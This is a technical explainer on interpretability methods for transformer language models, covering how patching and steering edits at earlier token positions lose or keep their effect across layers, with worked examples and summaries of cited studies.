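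Biran and colleagues also looked for the transfer to the final position, and in Llama 3 8B they first detected it around layer 10 for correct answers and layer 7 for wrong ones. When the answer was wrong, the model may have copied the state before finishing the first step. But in these cases, one of their tests counted any change in the generated text as transfer, and this looser criterion may explain some of the difference. Patchscopes also passes the state through further layers, so it may complete a lookup that was only partly done in the original state.

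Back-patching then corrected a third to two thirds of the wrong answers:

| Model | Layers | Corrected at "Imagine" | Corrected at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

These rates count a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160. With that many attempts per question, some could succeed by disturbing the wrong answer. The rates are therefore upper limits on what a single pair could achieve. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching in this form isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody would know which pair to choose.

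The back-patching results are weak evidence about late states at earlier positions. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at "Imagine" worked best with states from the lower layers. States from the upper layers worked best at the final position, where late information can affect the output anyway. These results show that some wrong answers come from processing steps that happen at the wrong depth, but they don't show that the model can still use the information that remains at "Imagine" near the end of the network.

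The gain is much smaller when one pair of layers is fixed in advance. *Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) moved hidden states from layer 15 to layer 8 in Llama 2 7B and trained a classifier to choose the positions. Accuracy on two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset rose from 18.45% to 23.63%, while asking the model to write out its reasoning gave 27.44%. The classifier chose nearly every position in the prompt, so this experiment doesn't isolate the earlier positions either, and layer 15 is only about halfway through the model's 32 layers.

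The image experiments are a better test. Nikankin and colleagues took image-token states from the second half of each model and inserted them into the first half, using the same setting for every question in a task. Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points across five tasks and three models, which closed about a third of the gap to the same tasks in text. Gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL-7B on recalling facts about pictured people and landmarks to 17.8 points for Pixtral-12B on judging the mood of a scene.

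Extra processing could produce such gains even if the late states contained nothing special. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the text versions of the tasks, and the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. That supports their view that the late image states hold information in a form that later positions could have used if it had been available earlier. But they chose the best-scoring layers for each task, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would with layers chosen in advance.

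For two-hop questions, the explanation for back-patching is still disputed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-step questions first became readable at the last token around layer 4, before the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject, around layer 6. That order doesn't fit a model that works through the steps one by one. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention selects among them. Back-patching would then help by recovering facts that the early layers had failed to recall.

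They found no such reversal in two-step questions, so their results don't contradict the timing that Biran and colleagues reported. Also, the model doesn't necessarily use an answer at layer 4 just because it is readable there. Liu and colleagues found that corrupting states in Llama 3 8B had a much weaker effect at the last tokens than at the subject, even though the answer was readable at the last tokens that early.

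A model could also have a permanent connection from late layers back to early ones. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) attributes some misreadings of context to tokens whose processing finishes too late for other tokens to use the result, and suggests recurrent connections as a remedy. *Back Attention* (2025) adds a connection of this kind, which lets lower layers attend to the states that higher layers produced in an ordinary first pass. A one-layer transformer trained with this connection learned faster than one trained without it. But training can shape the late states to suit the connection, so this result doesn't show how much an existing model could gain from its late states.

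## What else can make a late intervention weak?

Suppose an experimenter edits the state at "Italy" after layer 25 of a 32-layer model, and the model still answers "Rome". The final position may have finished reading the country by then. The answer would also stay the same if the edit was too small, if later components compensated for it, if it changed a part of the state that no component reads, or if other tokens held copies of the country. The measure might also be too coarse to register a real change. Most of these problems can also occur at the final position, where the state always has a route to the output through its own residual stream, so weak effects there show how much the other problems can weaken an intervention on their own.

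### Growing states

In GPT-2 XL, the length (norm) of a state grows by about 4.5% per layer on average, or roughly eightfold over the 48 layers. This may be because normalisation makes it hard for a layer to cancel exactly what earlier layers wrote, but easy to outweigh it with something slightly larger.

Attention and MLP blocks receive a normalised state, so the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the state's. If the vector has length $c$ and lies at right angles to a state of length $N$, its share of the new state's length is

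$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{N^2 + c^2}}.$$

A vector of length 20 is 20% as long as a state of length 100, but only 2% as long as a state of length 1,000. At the rate the state grows in GPT-2 XL, a steering vector that is 20% as long as the state after layer 10 would be about 5% as long as the state after layer 40.

Norm growth of 4.5% per layer is too gradual to explain an effect that disappears within two or three layers. It also doesn't make a late edit weaker than an early one for components that come after both. A vector added after layer 10 is still in the stream at layer 40, where the state has a larger norm. If the layers in between don't change their outputs in response, a head in layer 41 receives the same normalised state as if the vector had been added after layer 40. The early edit is stronger because layers 11 to 40 also receive it, at first as a larger share of the state, and can amplify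 it or copy it elsewhere.

Replacing the whole state avoids the problem. After layer 25, the state at "France" is about as long as the one at "Italy", so the swap changes the normalised state by the full difference between two ordinary states. With a steering vector, the experimenter can set $c$ to a fixed percentage of the state's length at each layer, then raise that percentage. If an effect appears only at higher percentages, this suggests the first edit was too small.

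Increasing the steering strength $c$ can't restore a lost route, though. As $c$ grows, the normalised state approaches the direction of the steering vector, which limits what a head can copy from it. Very strong edits also produce states unlike any the model computes from text, so a change in the answer may reflect general damage to the model's computation.

### Compensation by later components

When an experimenter removes one component's output, later components may change theirs in a way that offsets the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for individual attention heads. They started from a head's direct effect (DE), which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change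 in the direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, and removing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later changes have made up the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. In this and other models, many later-layer heads showed self-repair on the tokens where they had the largest direct effect. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes replacing a helpful head's output even raised the correct token's logit.

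Later layers can partly compensate for an intervention. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers at the final position of a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they removed the output of attention layer 18. Late MLPs that normally lowered the top answer's logit also lowered it less. Over 1,209 factual prompts, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout doesn't explain the compensation.

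This kind of compensation needs layers above the intervention. In the very late layers of the same model, few components were left to respond, and removing a contribution affected the logits almost directly. Compensation should therefore weaken an edit at the final position most in the middle of the network and less near the end. An edit at "Italy", however, becomes weaker towards the end because fewer routes to the final position remain.

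**Rescaling by the final normalisation.** One form of self-repair needs no later attention or MLP. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final state, and normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything left in the state. If $S$ is the divisor in the ordinary run and $S'$ the divisor after the removal, Rushing and Nanda show that, for a head with nothing but the final normalisation after it,

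$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 12, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.24 - 0.51 = -0.27$, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets nearly half of the loss.

For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and on all of them when the replacement was a vector of zeros. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that, across many layers, rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rescaling affects the logit difference less, because it multiplies both answers' logits by the same factor. If "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 in the example above, rescaling adds only 0.08 to the lead.

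Removing a component can also stop a later layer from erasing part of that component's effect. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this reduced erasure. When they removed a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP, made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

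Something similar happens without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. They report that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's addition, and suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs extreme strengths. But the corrections were most pronounced in the first two thirds of the layers, so they don't explain well why steering can work in the middle of a network and fail near the end. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

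The self-repair experiments removed one contribution and left the rest of the state in place. Swapping the whole state at "Italy" leaves no information there from which a later layer could rebuild Italy. If the model still answers "Rome", the information must come from another token or from what the final position has already read. Rescaling and reduced erasure at the final position may reduce the effect of the swap, but they can't supply the information that the country is Italy.

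To test for compensation, researchers repeat the intervention while freezing later components at their outputs from the ordinary run. If the effect grows, those components had been offsetting it. Rushing and Nanda ran this test both with the final divisor free to change and with it frozen, to isolate the contribution of rescaling.

The test must change when the edit is at a position before the output's. McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at the output's own position affect it directly. If the experimenter edits "Italy" and freezes every later component, the effect is therefore zero, whatever made the original intervention weak. The experimenter must instead let the heads at the final position read the edited state and freeze everything else. The experimenter then compares the effect of these reads alone with the effect when all later components can respond.

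### Directions that no component reads

A probe can learn any direction that separates two groups of states, which may not be the direction the model uses. Suppose a state has two features that always have the same sign in ordinary text. Later heads read the first, which is +1 or −1, but no component reads the second, which is +3 or −3. The difference between the average positive and negative states then points mostly along the unread feature, so adding a vector of length 1 in this direction changes the feature the heads read by only 0.32. A probe could also rely entirely on the unread feature and classify every state correctly, but steering along its direction would have no effect on the output.

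An intervention at the final position can't fail because it has lost its route to the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. They broke down the state at the last prompt token after layer 20 into many learned features, using a second network called a sparse autoencoder. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and again by how strongly the model's true-or-false margin responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

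Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. In repeated runs with different samples the gap was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%, so the features that ranked highly only for the probe had a weak but not negligible effect. Tiwari and colleagues got a stronger effect when they selected features by how active they were as well as by their alignment with the probe. Removing those features flipped 17.6% of answers.

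*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested syntax with sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who leaves. A model that picks the nearest name would answer "Mary". Qwen3-0.6B Instruct got 18 of 24 questions about such sentences wrong, although a probe on its states identified the right person about 90% of the time. Steering along a probe's direction corrected none of the 18 answers at any strength. Reversing the direction made none of the 14 correct answers wrong for sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is the one who leaves.

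Lu and colleagues then replaced the whole states at both names and the verb with states from another sentence. At layer 26 of this 28-layer model, the patch corrected answers 37 percentage points more often when the model had the right assignment in the donor sentence than when it had the wrong one. The patched tokens come before the answer, so at least one of them still had a route to the output ten layers above the probe's best layer. A lost route is therefore an unlikely reason for the failure of steering. But they patched the three tokens together, so the open route may have started at a token they hadn't steered.

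The probe's direction may also have encoded which verb the sentence contained rather than who leaves. In the smaller models, its accuracy on the "promised" type of sentence fell sharply when the verb was absent from its training data. The size of the patching effect is uncertain, because the benchmark has only 48 sentences and 37 points is the best result among several layers.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) steered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. The probes separated the target classes almost perfectly from the earliest stage, after 1,000 training steps. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, steering along the probe's direction had no clearer effect than steering with random vectors of the same length. Four of the other five effects were the opposite of what was intended, and all four occurred within the first 2,000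 steps.

Many of the null results from early in training are unsurprising because the models could barely do the tasks then. The null results from the end of training are more informative because the 2.8-billion-parameter model's own answer scores separated right from wrong answers well by that point, yet steering still had no detectable effect.

Xun argues that the edits weren't too weak, because the effect stayed flat as their strength increased. In the largest model at the end of training, an edit of length 1 is also about half the typical size of the state's component along the probe direction. But the paper doesn't give the range of strengths or the token position of the edits. If the edits were small compared with the whole state, or made at a position that later heads no longer read, steering would fail along both the probe direction and random directions. Comparing them with random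 edits of the same length therefore can't rule out either problem.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control to separate the effect of an edit's direction from that of its size. In Chameleon-7B, removing a direction that separates text states from image states hurt spatial tasks more than symbolic ones, by 15.2 percentage points. Random directions that removed an equal amount of the state's energy (its squared length) produced a gap of −1.9 points, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result.

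In two other models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images, spatial information was readable in both pathways. In one of them, BAGEL, removing a direction from the generation pathway lowered spatial accuracy by 16.8 points more than symbolic accuracy. In the understanding pathway, none of the directions or small groups of directions that Zhang and colleagues tried had a selective effect.

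All four studies are 2026 preprints, and none has been fully replicated independently. Xun repeated the work on OLMo-2, but only at two model sizes, and rates the result as weak support. The final-position experiment in Gemma is the clearest, because the route to the output was open and the model kept giving valid answers. Together, the four studies make it likely that a probe's direction is often a poor one for steering, but they don't show that steering fails because of depth.

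Replacing the whole state is again the simplest check, since it changes both the features the model uses and those it doesn't. If this works but an edit along the probe's direction at the same position and layer fails, the direction was probably wrong or the edit too small. The experimenter can find out which by first making the edit stronger and then trying edits of the same size in other directions.

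**The subspace-patching illusion.** Patching part of a state can also change the output even when patching all of it does not. Suppose feature A is +1 for Italy and −1 for France, but no component uses it. Feature B strongly affects the answer but is 0 for both countries. Written as (A, B), Italy's state is $(1, 0)$ and France's is $(-1, 0)$. Swapping the whole state leaves B at 0, so the answer stays the same.

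Now suppose the experimenter patches only the direction halfway between A and B, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states' components along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patched state is

$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, -1).$$

B is now −1, a value it never has for either country, and the answer may change. The patch has activated a pathway that is dormant in both ordinary runs.

If a partial patch at "Italy" in a late layer redirects the answer but a whole-state patch does not, the model can still read something from that position, but it may not normally get the country from there. Patching A and B separately would expose the illusion, because neither patch would have any effect.

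### Copies at other positions

Changing one state leaves the information intact elsewhere if the model holds more than one copy of it. A text may name Italy twice, or an early head may copy the country from "Italy" to the question mark. Suppose three copies contribute equally to the final position and together give "Rome" a lead of 10 over "Paris". Reversing one contribution still leaves "Rome" ahead by 3.3. Reversing two puts "Paris" ahead by 3.3, and reversing all three puts it ahead by 10.

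In this example the effects of the three changes add up, but copies can also act as backups that matter only when the others are missing. Changing the state at "Italy" may make its key match the final position's query less well. Attention then shifts to the other copies, which contribute more. Patching any one copy may therefore have almost no effect, even though patching all of them together changes the answer.

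Redundancy can look just like a lost route because it often begins partway through the network. If attention copies the country to the question mark's position in layer 10, the effect of a swap at "Italy" drops around that layer, even if the country doesn't reach the final position until layer 20.

Patching one token at a time can therefore locate the transition layer too early. The experimenter should also patch all the earlier positions at once, using their states from the question about France. If the answer changes to "Paris", the final position still depended on at least one of them. Patching smaller groups can then show which tokens hold the copies.

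Denoising is useful here too. If inserting the ordinary "Italy" state into the question about France is enough to change the answer to "Rome", information at that position can still reach the output.

### Measures that hide the effect

When a model is confident in its answer, a large change in the logits can barely change the probabilities. Suppose only "Rome" and "Paris" are plausible, and the logit for "Rome" is 10 higher. The probability of "Rome" is then 0.99995, and cutting its lead to 6 only reduces that to 0.998. If the lead were 1 instead, the same drop of 4 would put "Paris" ahead and reduce the probability of "Rome" from 0.73 to 0.05.

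Small samples make accuracy even less sensitive. Lu and colleagues counted how many answers flipped, and none of the 18 wrong ones did. Even if steering corrected 15% of such answers on average, a sample of 18 would show no corrections about one time in twenty. The margins did move at high strengths, but towards whichever option the model favoured under strong disturbance, whether or not it was correct. So a more sensitive measure can detect a change without showing that the change concerns the information being tested.

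Averages can also hide effects of opposite sign. If a patch raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average change is zero. The self-repair results varied so much between tokens that an average alone would have described them poorly. Plotting the change for each prompt avoids this problem.

For the swap at "Italy", the experimenter should report the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" and a measure of change across all tokens, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions with and without the patch. A useful control is to patch in a state from another question about Italy instead of the one about France. If both patches cause the same small change, the change probably comes from the replacement itself. If only the state for France moves the logit difference towards "Paris", information about the country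 still reaches the output.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a small edit or a swap at "Italy" after layer 25 has left the answer at "Rome". Four further tests at the same depth can help to find the reason:

1. **Source patch:** replace the whole state at "Italy" with the state from the question about France.
2. **Final patch:** do the same at the final position.
3. **Knockout:** block the final position from reading "Italy" in all later layers.
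4. **Freezing:** repeat the source patch, but freeze all later components except the final position's reads of "Italy".

The table gives the expected results for each cause acting alone. For every cause except a lost route, it assumes that the final position still has to read the country.

| Cause | Source patch | Final patch | Knockout | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost route | still "Rome" | "Paris" | still "Rome" | still no effect |
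| Edit too small | "Paris" | weak, since later reads bring Italy back | "Rome" loses support | little difference |
| Compensation | weaker than the reads alone would produce | may also be weak | less damage than expected | the effect grows |
| Unread direction | "Paris" | weak, since later reads bring Italy back | "Rome" loses support | little difference |
| Copies elsewhere | still "Rome", but "Paris" if all copies change | weak, since later reads bring Italy back | little damage unless it covers all copies | little difference |
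| Coarse measure | still "Rome", but its lead shrinks | the lead may shrink | the lead may shrink | little difference |

Several causes can act together, and a half-complete transfer gives intermediate results. The final patch is especially useful because it distinguishes a lost route from copies in other tokens, two causes that give the same result in the source patch. If the transfer is complete, the final position already holds the information needed for the answer, so replacing its state should produce "Paris". If other tokens still hold the country, later layers should read it from them and restore "Rome".

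For questions about capitals, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments exclude most of the alternatives. They swapped whole states, so the edits were neither too small nor limited to a direction the model doesn't use. Their noise test also makes it unlikely that copies of the information at other tokens explain the weak effect in the late layers. Any component that compensated for the noise must have used information already at the final position. They may still have missed smaller effects, because they recorded only accuracy.

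## When does a late state at an earlier position still matter?

A state at an earlier position matters as long as a later position still has to read from it. In questions about capitals, those reads are mostly finished two thirds of the way up the network, but in arithmetic and SQuAD they can continue through much later layers. Reads tend to happen late when the model must first compute what to look for. A state that isn't needed to predict the next token can also be needed for a token generated much later.

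### Fetching an answer from the prompt

To answer a question about a story, the final position needs both the question and the relevant detail of the story. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) tested which arrives first. They built ORION, a collection of 15 retrieval tasks in six areas, including question answering, translation and code. They tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on the tasks each could solve. Within a task, any prompt's request has a correct answer in any other prompt's context.

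Suppose a donor prompt tells a story about Alice in Lima and asks for the city. A recipient prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. Variengien and Winsor ran the recipient prompt but replaced the state at its final position, after one layer, with the donor's. For Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, their results correspond to these answers:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the inserted state supplies |
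|---|---|---|
| before 13 | "Bob" | nothing that decides the answer |
| about 16 | "Paris" | the donor's question |
| after 27 | "Lima" | the donor's answer |

When patched in the middle layers, the model answers the donor's question from the recipient's story as accurately as it normally answers questions. Patching at layer 14 produced this answer no more often than chance, while patching at layer 15 produced it at the model's normal accuracy. The question therefore seems to reach the final position quite abruptly, and the model retrieves the answer from the story in later layers.

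These patches change the final position, but they also show what would happen if an experimenter changed the earlier ones. The layers above $k$ receive nothing except the states after layer $k$. Giving the recipient $x_2$ the donor's final state leaves them with the same states as giving the donor $x_1$ all of the recipient's earlier states. For prompts of equal length,

$$\mathrm{out}\big(x_2;\ h_T^k \leftarrow h_T^k(x_1)\big) = \mathrm{out}\big(x_1;\ h_t^k \leftarrow h_t^k(x_2)\ \text{for all } t<T\big).$$

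We can also take the question about Lima as the prompt of interest and replace the states at every position before its last. If we replace them in the early layers, the model answers "Bob", because the new states supply both a different question and a different story. Around layer 16 it answers "Paris", because the final position already holds the question about the city but the model still takes the city from the new story. After layer 27 the answer stays "Lima". The question's tokens therefore stop affecting the answer about ten layers before the story's tokens do.

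This predicts that replacing the state at "Lima" with the one for "Paris" can still change the answer after layer 16 but will hardly change it after layer 27. The first half is less certain, because Variengien and Winsor replaced the states at all the earlier positions together. If only the state at "Lima" is replaced, a copy of "Lima" at another token could preserve the answer. Some influence may also remain above layer 27, where the donor's answer first reached 80% of the probability the model normally gives to correct answers, because they chose this threshold arbitrarily.

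A closer study of Pythia-2.8B supports the idea that late heads read the entity itself. Variengien and Winsor patched the final state from prompts asking for the character's name into prompts asking for the season. Heads in later layers that had attended to the season now attended to the name, and the model gave the name with an average probability of 0.69. Their attention was only about 7% lower than when the prompt asks for the name. But changing only where the heads attended within the story raised the name's probability to just 0.14. Late MLPs at the final position contributed less in this case, so reading the right token isn't enough to produce the answer.

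The heads that retrieve the answer also vary with the prompt. One head in layer 20 contributes directly to the answer when the city is Valencia but not when it is another city. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of their most important components, compared with 83% when Variengien and Winsor repeated the measurement on the same prompt. The last important read may therefore occur at different layers even for two stories that differ only in the city.

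The combined answer appeared strongly in 98 of the 106 pairs of models and tasks. In large models, the exceptions were tasks that only required continuing a repeated pattern, possibly because these models carry out both steps in the same layers. In the factual recall tasks, the middle-layer patch transferred the relation and left the subject unchanged, which fits the order Geva and colleagues found with knockout.

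Variengien and Winsor also used the late reads to protect models from misleading text. When they added a passage to the story that led Pythia-12B to name the wrong city, its accuracy fell to 15.5%. Replacing the final position's middle-layer state with one from a trusted prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. The misleading passage was still in the states at earlier positions, but the request in the new state led the later layers to retrieve the right city.

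### Two names in the same sentence

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, is a more detailed example because researchers have identified the heads that read from earlier positions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and across such sentences the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases. In outline, it detects that "John" occurs twice, excludes that name and copies the other.

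Wang and colleagues traced this process back from the output with path patching. This replaces what one component sends to another while holding the other attention heads at their ordinary outputs. The main reads, with layers counted from 0 as in their paper, are:

| State read | Read from | Layers | What the read contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| first "John" and the token after it | second "John" | 0–6 | that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
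| second "John" | final position | 7 and 8 | which name to avoid |
| "Mary" | final position | 9 and 10 | the answer |

The four heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the location of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. This information enters the queries of the three main heads in layers 9 and 10, which attend to "Mary" and copy it as the answer. The state at the second "John" thus affects the output by changing where later heads attend.

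Suppose an experimenter edits one of these states after layer 8. Editing the state at the second "John" should have little effect, because the heads that read it have already run. Replacing the state at "Mary" with the one for another name should still change the answer, since the main heads that copy "Mary" run in later layers. An experimenter who tested only the second "John" could wrongly conclude that the model no longer depends on the earlier positions.

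Removing the heads that read "Mary" is a poor way to test this. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because backup heads in layers 9 to 11 took over. Replacing the state at "Mary" avoids much of this problem, because the backup heads that attend there would also read the new name.

An edit at "Mary" may even have the opposite of its intended effect near the end of the network. After layer 10, only the heads of layer 11 can read that state, and the one with the largest direct effect lowers the logit of the name it attends to. If the experimenter replaces "Mary" with "Anna" in that state, the head should lower "Anna" instead of "Mary", which would increase the lead of "Mary" over "Anna". Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but their description of the head implies it. A weak effect in the wrong direction can therefore occur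 even when a later head reads the edited state.

### Information that travels through other tokens

When information travels through a relay, the position where it started loses influence and the relay gains influence. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured this by taking words that Llama 2 7B normally represents as one token and splitting them into two to six pieces. They then compared the state at the last piece, near the end of the network, with the state the model computes for the unsplit word. A close match means the model has put the word back together.

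To find the relays, Busigin and Pinter paired words that differed only in their first piece, such as two words ending in "ic-ipa-tion". In each pair, the model had recovered one whole word well but not the other. They ran the model on the well-recovered word but replaced the states of its middle pieces with those from the other word. Because the middle tokens were the same in both words, any harm had to come from the information those positions had received from earlier pieces.

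Each middle position mattered only within a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each position. In a five-piece word, changing the state at the second piece can therefore have no effect at a layer where changing the fourth still does. Replacing all the middle states together reduced the match by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In the five-piece words, the joint loss was 1.6 times the sum of the separate losses, which suggests that the middle states partly compensate for one another.

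These windows are all early in the network. Even with six pieces, the last position held most of the information needed by layer 6 of 32. The experiment shows how the useful position moves along a word, but it doesn't show that relays keep late states important. It also artificially split words that are normally single tokens, and names that always take several tokens may work differently.

Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models and found that the depth of the transfer also varied with how a model represents token positions. In models with rotary position encoding, which most recent models use, the first piece of a two-piece word stopped being essential by layer 1 or 2. In models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2, it remained essential through layers 5 to 8. A change after layer 4 could therefore come too late in a rotary model but still matter in one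 with learned position vectors.

Relays can also occur in much higher layers. In the rhyming experiment on Gemma-3-27B, where the effect moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30 of 62, Ma and Rui identified five heads in layers 28 and 30 that make the transfer. They ran the original couplet with only the rhyme word's state replaced and recorded these heads' outputs at the line break. Inserting just those five outputs into an ordinary run produced the other rhyme in 57% of samples, close to the 63% from replacing the line break's whole state. Inserting MLP outputs had no effect.

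Steering showed the same pattern. Adding a rhyme direction at the line break produced the intended rhyme in 85 to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds that steering at the line break works somewhat less well than steering at the rhyme word, and suggests that some information bypasses the line break. If so, later tokens would get the rhyme from both the line break and the rhyme word.

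Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have no such relay at the line break. Ma and Rui report that replacing the rhyme word's state worked at every layer in these models, though the architecture rules out any effect from a replacement after the last layer. If the late-layer results hold up on more than five pairs of prompts, they are among the clearest cases of a late state that still affects the output. *What's the plan?* finds that steering at the rhyme word usually works in lower layers, so the result may depend on the model or the method. The model also writes several words before the rhyme, and it can read the changed state again at each one.

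### Tokens further on in the answer

When a model generates text, each new token attends in every layer to the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens (the cache). The keys and values for position $t$ at layer $k$ are computed from $h_t^{k-1}$, so a change to $h_t^l$ alters the cache in layers $l+1$ to $L$ but not in the lower layers. The altered entries stay in the cache for the rest of the answer.

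A change can therefore leave the next token the same and still affect a later one. Suppose an experimenter replaces the state at "Italy" after layer 25, and the model still begins its answer with "Rome". If it continues with "is the capital of", the next token has to name the country. The heads that copy this name may be in later layers than those that helped to find the capital, just as the heads that copy "Mary" are in later layers than those that read "John". The model could then write "Rome is the capital of France", but an experiment that recorded only the first token would report no effect.

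A longer answer allows more reads of the changed state, but only in the same layers. If the state is changed after layer 31 of a 32-layer model, each new token can read the change only in layer 32. In an answer of 100 tokens, this read can happen up to 100 times, each time with a different query.

Later positions still cannot attend to the state after the last layer, because no layer computes keys or values from it. Changing the last layer's cached keys and values is a different intervention, and it can affect the output because every new token can attend to them.

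In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues used the cache in this way to make models write out more of their reasoning. After the model had processed the prompt, they made one edit, adding vectors to a single token's cached keys and values in every layer. They also appended a neutral token, such as a line break, to the prompt so that the computation that followed would read the altered entries. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 74.3% to 79.3%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.5% to 67.2%. One edit to a token's cached entries can therefore influence a whole answer, but these results don't show how much the upper layers contribute, because all the layers were changed together.

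**Positions in the generated text.** Every position in the model's own answer was once the final position, where the state determines the next word. After the model has written "The capital is", changing the state at "is" before the next word is chosen can turn "Rome" into "Paris", even if the change comes after the last layer. The new word then enters the network as the next token's embedding, and all later positions can attend to it from the first layer onwards.

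A change after the last layer can influence the rest of the answer only by changing the next token. If the model picks "Rome" anyway, everything that follows is the same as without the change. A change in a lower layer can also alter the cache, so later tokens may differ even when the next one doesn't. Once the model has written its next token, changing the state after the last layer at "is" has no effect on the text that follows.

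Steering in late layers can work during generation and fail on the prompt. Adding a vector at every new token changes each position while it is still the last one, when its state feeds directly into the output. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of adding a vector of the same relative size in the same layer at an earlier token.

Outputting a token also lets information from the last layers return to the first. If a model computes an intermediate result too late for its remaining layers to use, it can output the result as a token, which it then processes from the first layer at the next position. Back-patching does something similar artificially, but it moves the whole state, while a token carries only the choice of one word.

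The tokens a model has already written can also make it unclear how an early change reached a later word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering features for a rhyme also changed the words before the rhyme. The text diverged from the original more than under ordinary random sampling in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *What's the plan?* finds a shorter-range version in question answering. Models steered towards a noun that starts with a consonant wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before reaching the noun.

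The final rhyme may then change because later tokens attend to the edited state, because the words in between now lead to a different ending, or both. An experimenter can separate these effects by keeping the original words in between fixed and measuring whether the probability of the rhyme still changes. If it does, the edited state affects the rhyme even when the wording stays the same.

### Choosing the layer and position

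Before choosing a layer to intervene on, the experimenter should find out where the model reads from the candidate token in the task. The first step is to identify the output token that should change and the position from which the model predicts it. Blocking attention from that position to the candidate token, in a sliding window of layers, shows roughly where the direct reads end. Blocking attention from the tokens in between to the candidate shows whether they relay its information. Replacing the candidate's whole state at each layer in turn then confirms how late a change can still affect the output.

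An edit changes the answer most when it comes before the first important read. An edit between two reads leaves the final position with a mixture of old and new information. In GPT-2 small, an experimenter who wants to change which name the model avoids should edit the second "John" before layer 7, counting from 0. To change the name the model copies, the experimenter can edit "Mary" as late as layer 8, before the main copying heads begin. After the last important read, the experimenter has to edit whichever position now holds the information, which may be a relay or the final position.

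For a longer answer, the experimenter should repeat the test for the particular words that matter, because an edit made too late in the network to change the first word may still change the tenth. The edit must also persist, so if the software recomputes the whole text for each new token instead of using a cache, it has to reapply the edit each time. Otherwise, the original state will return after one token.
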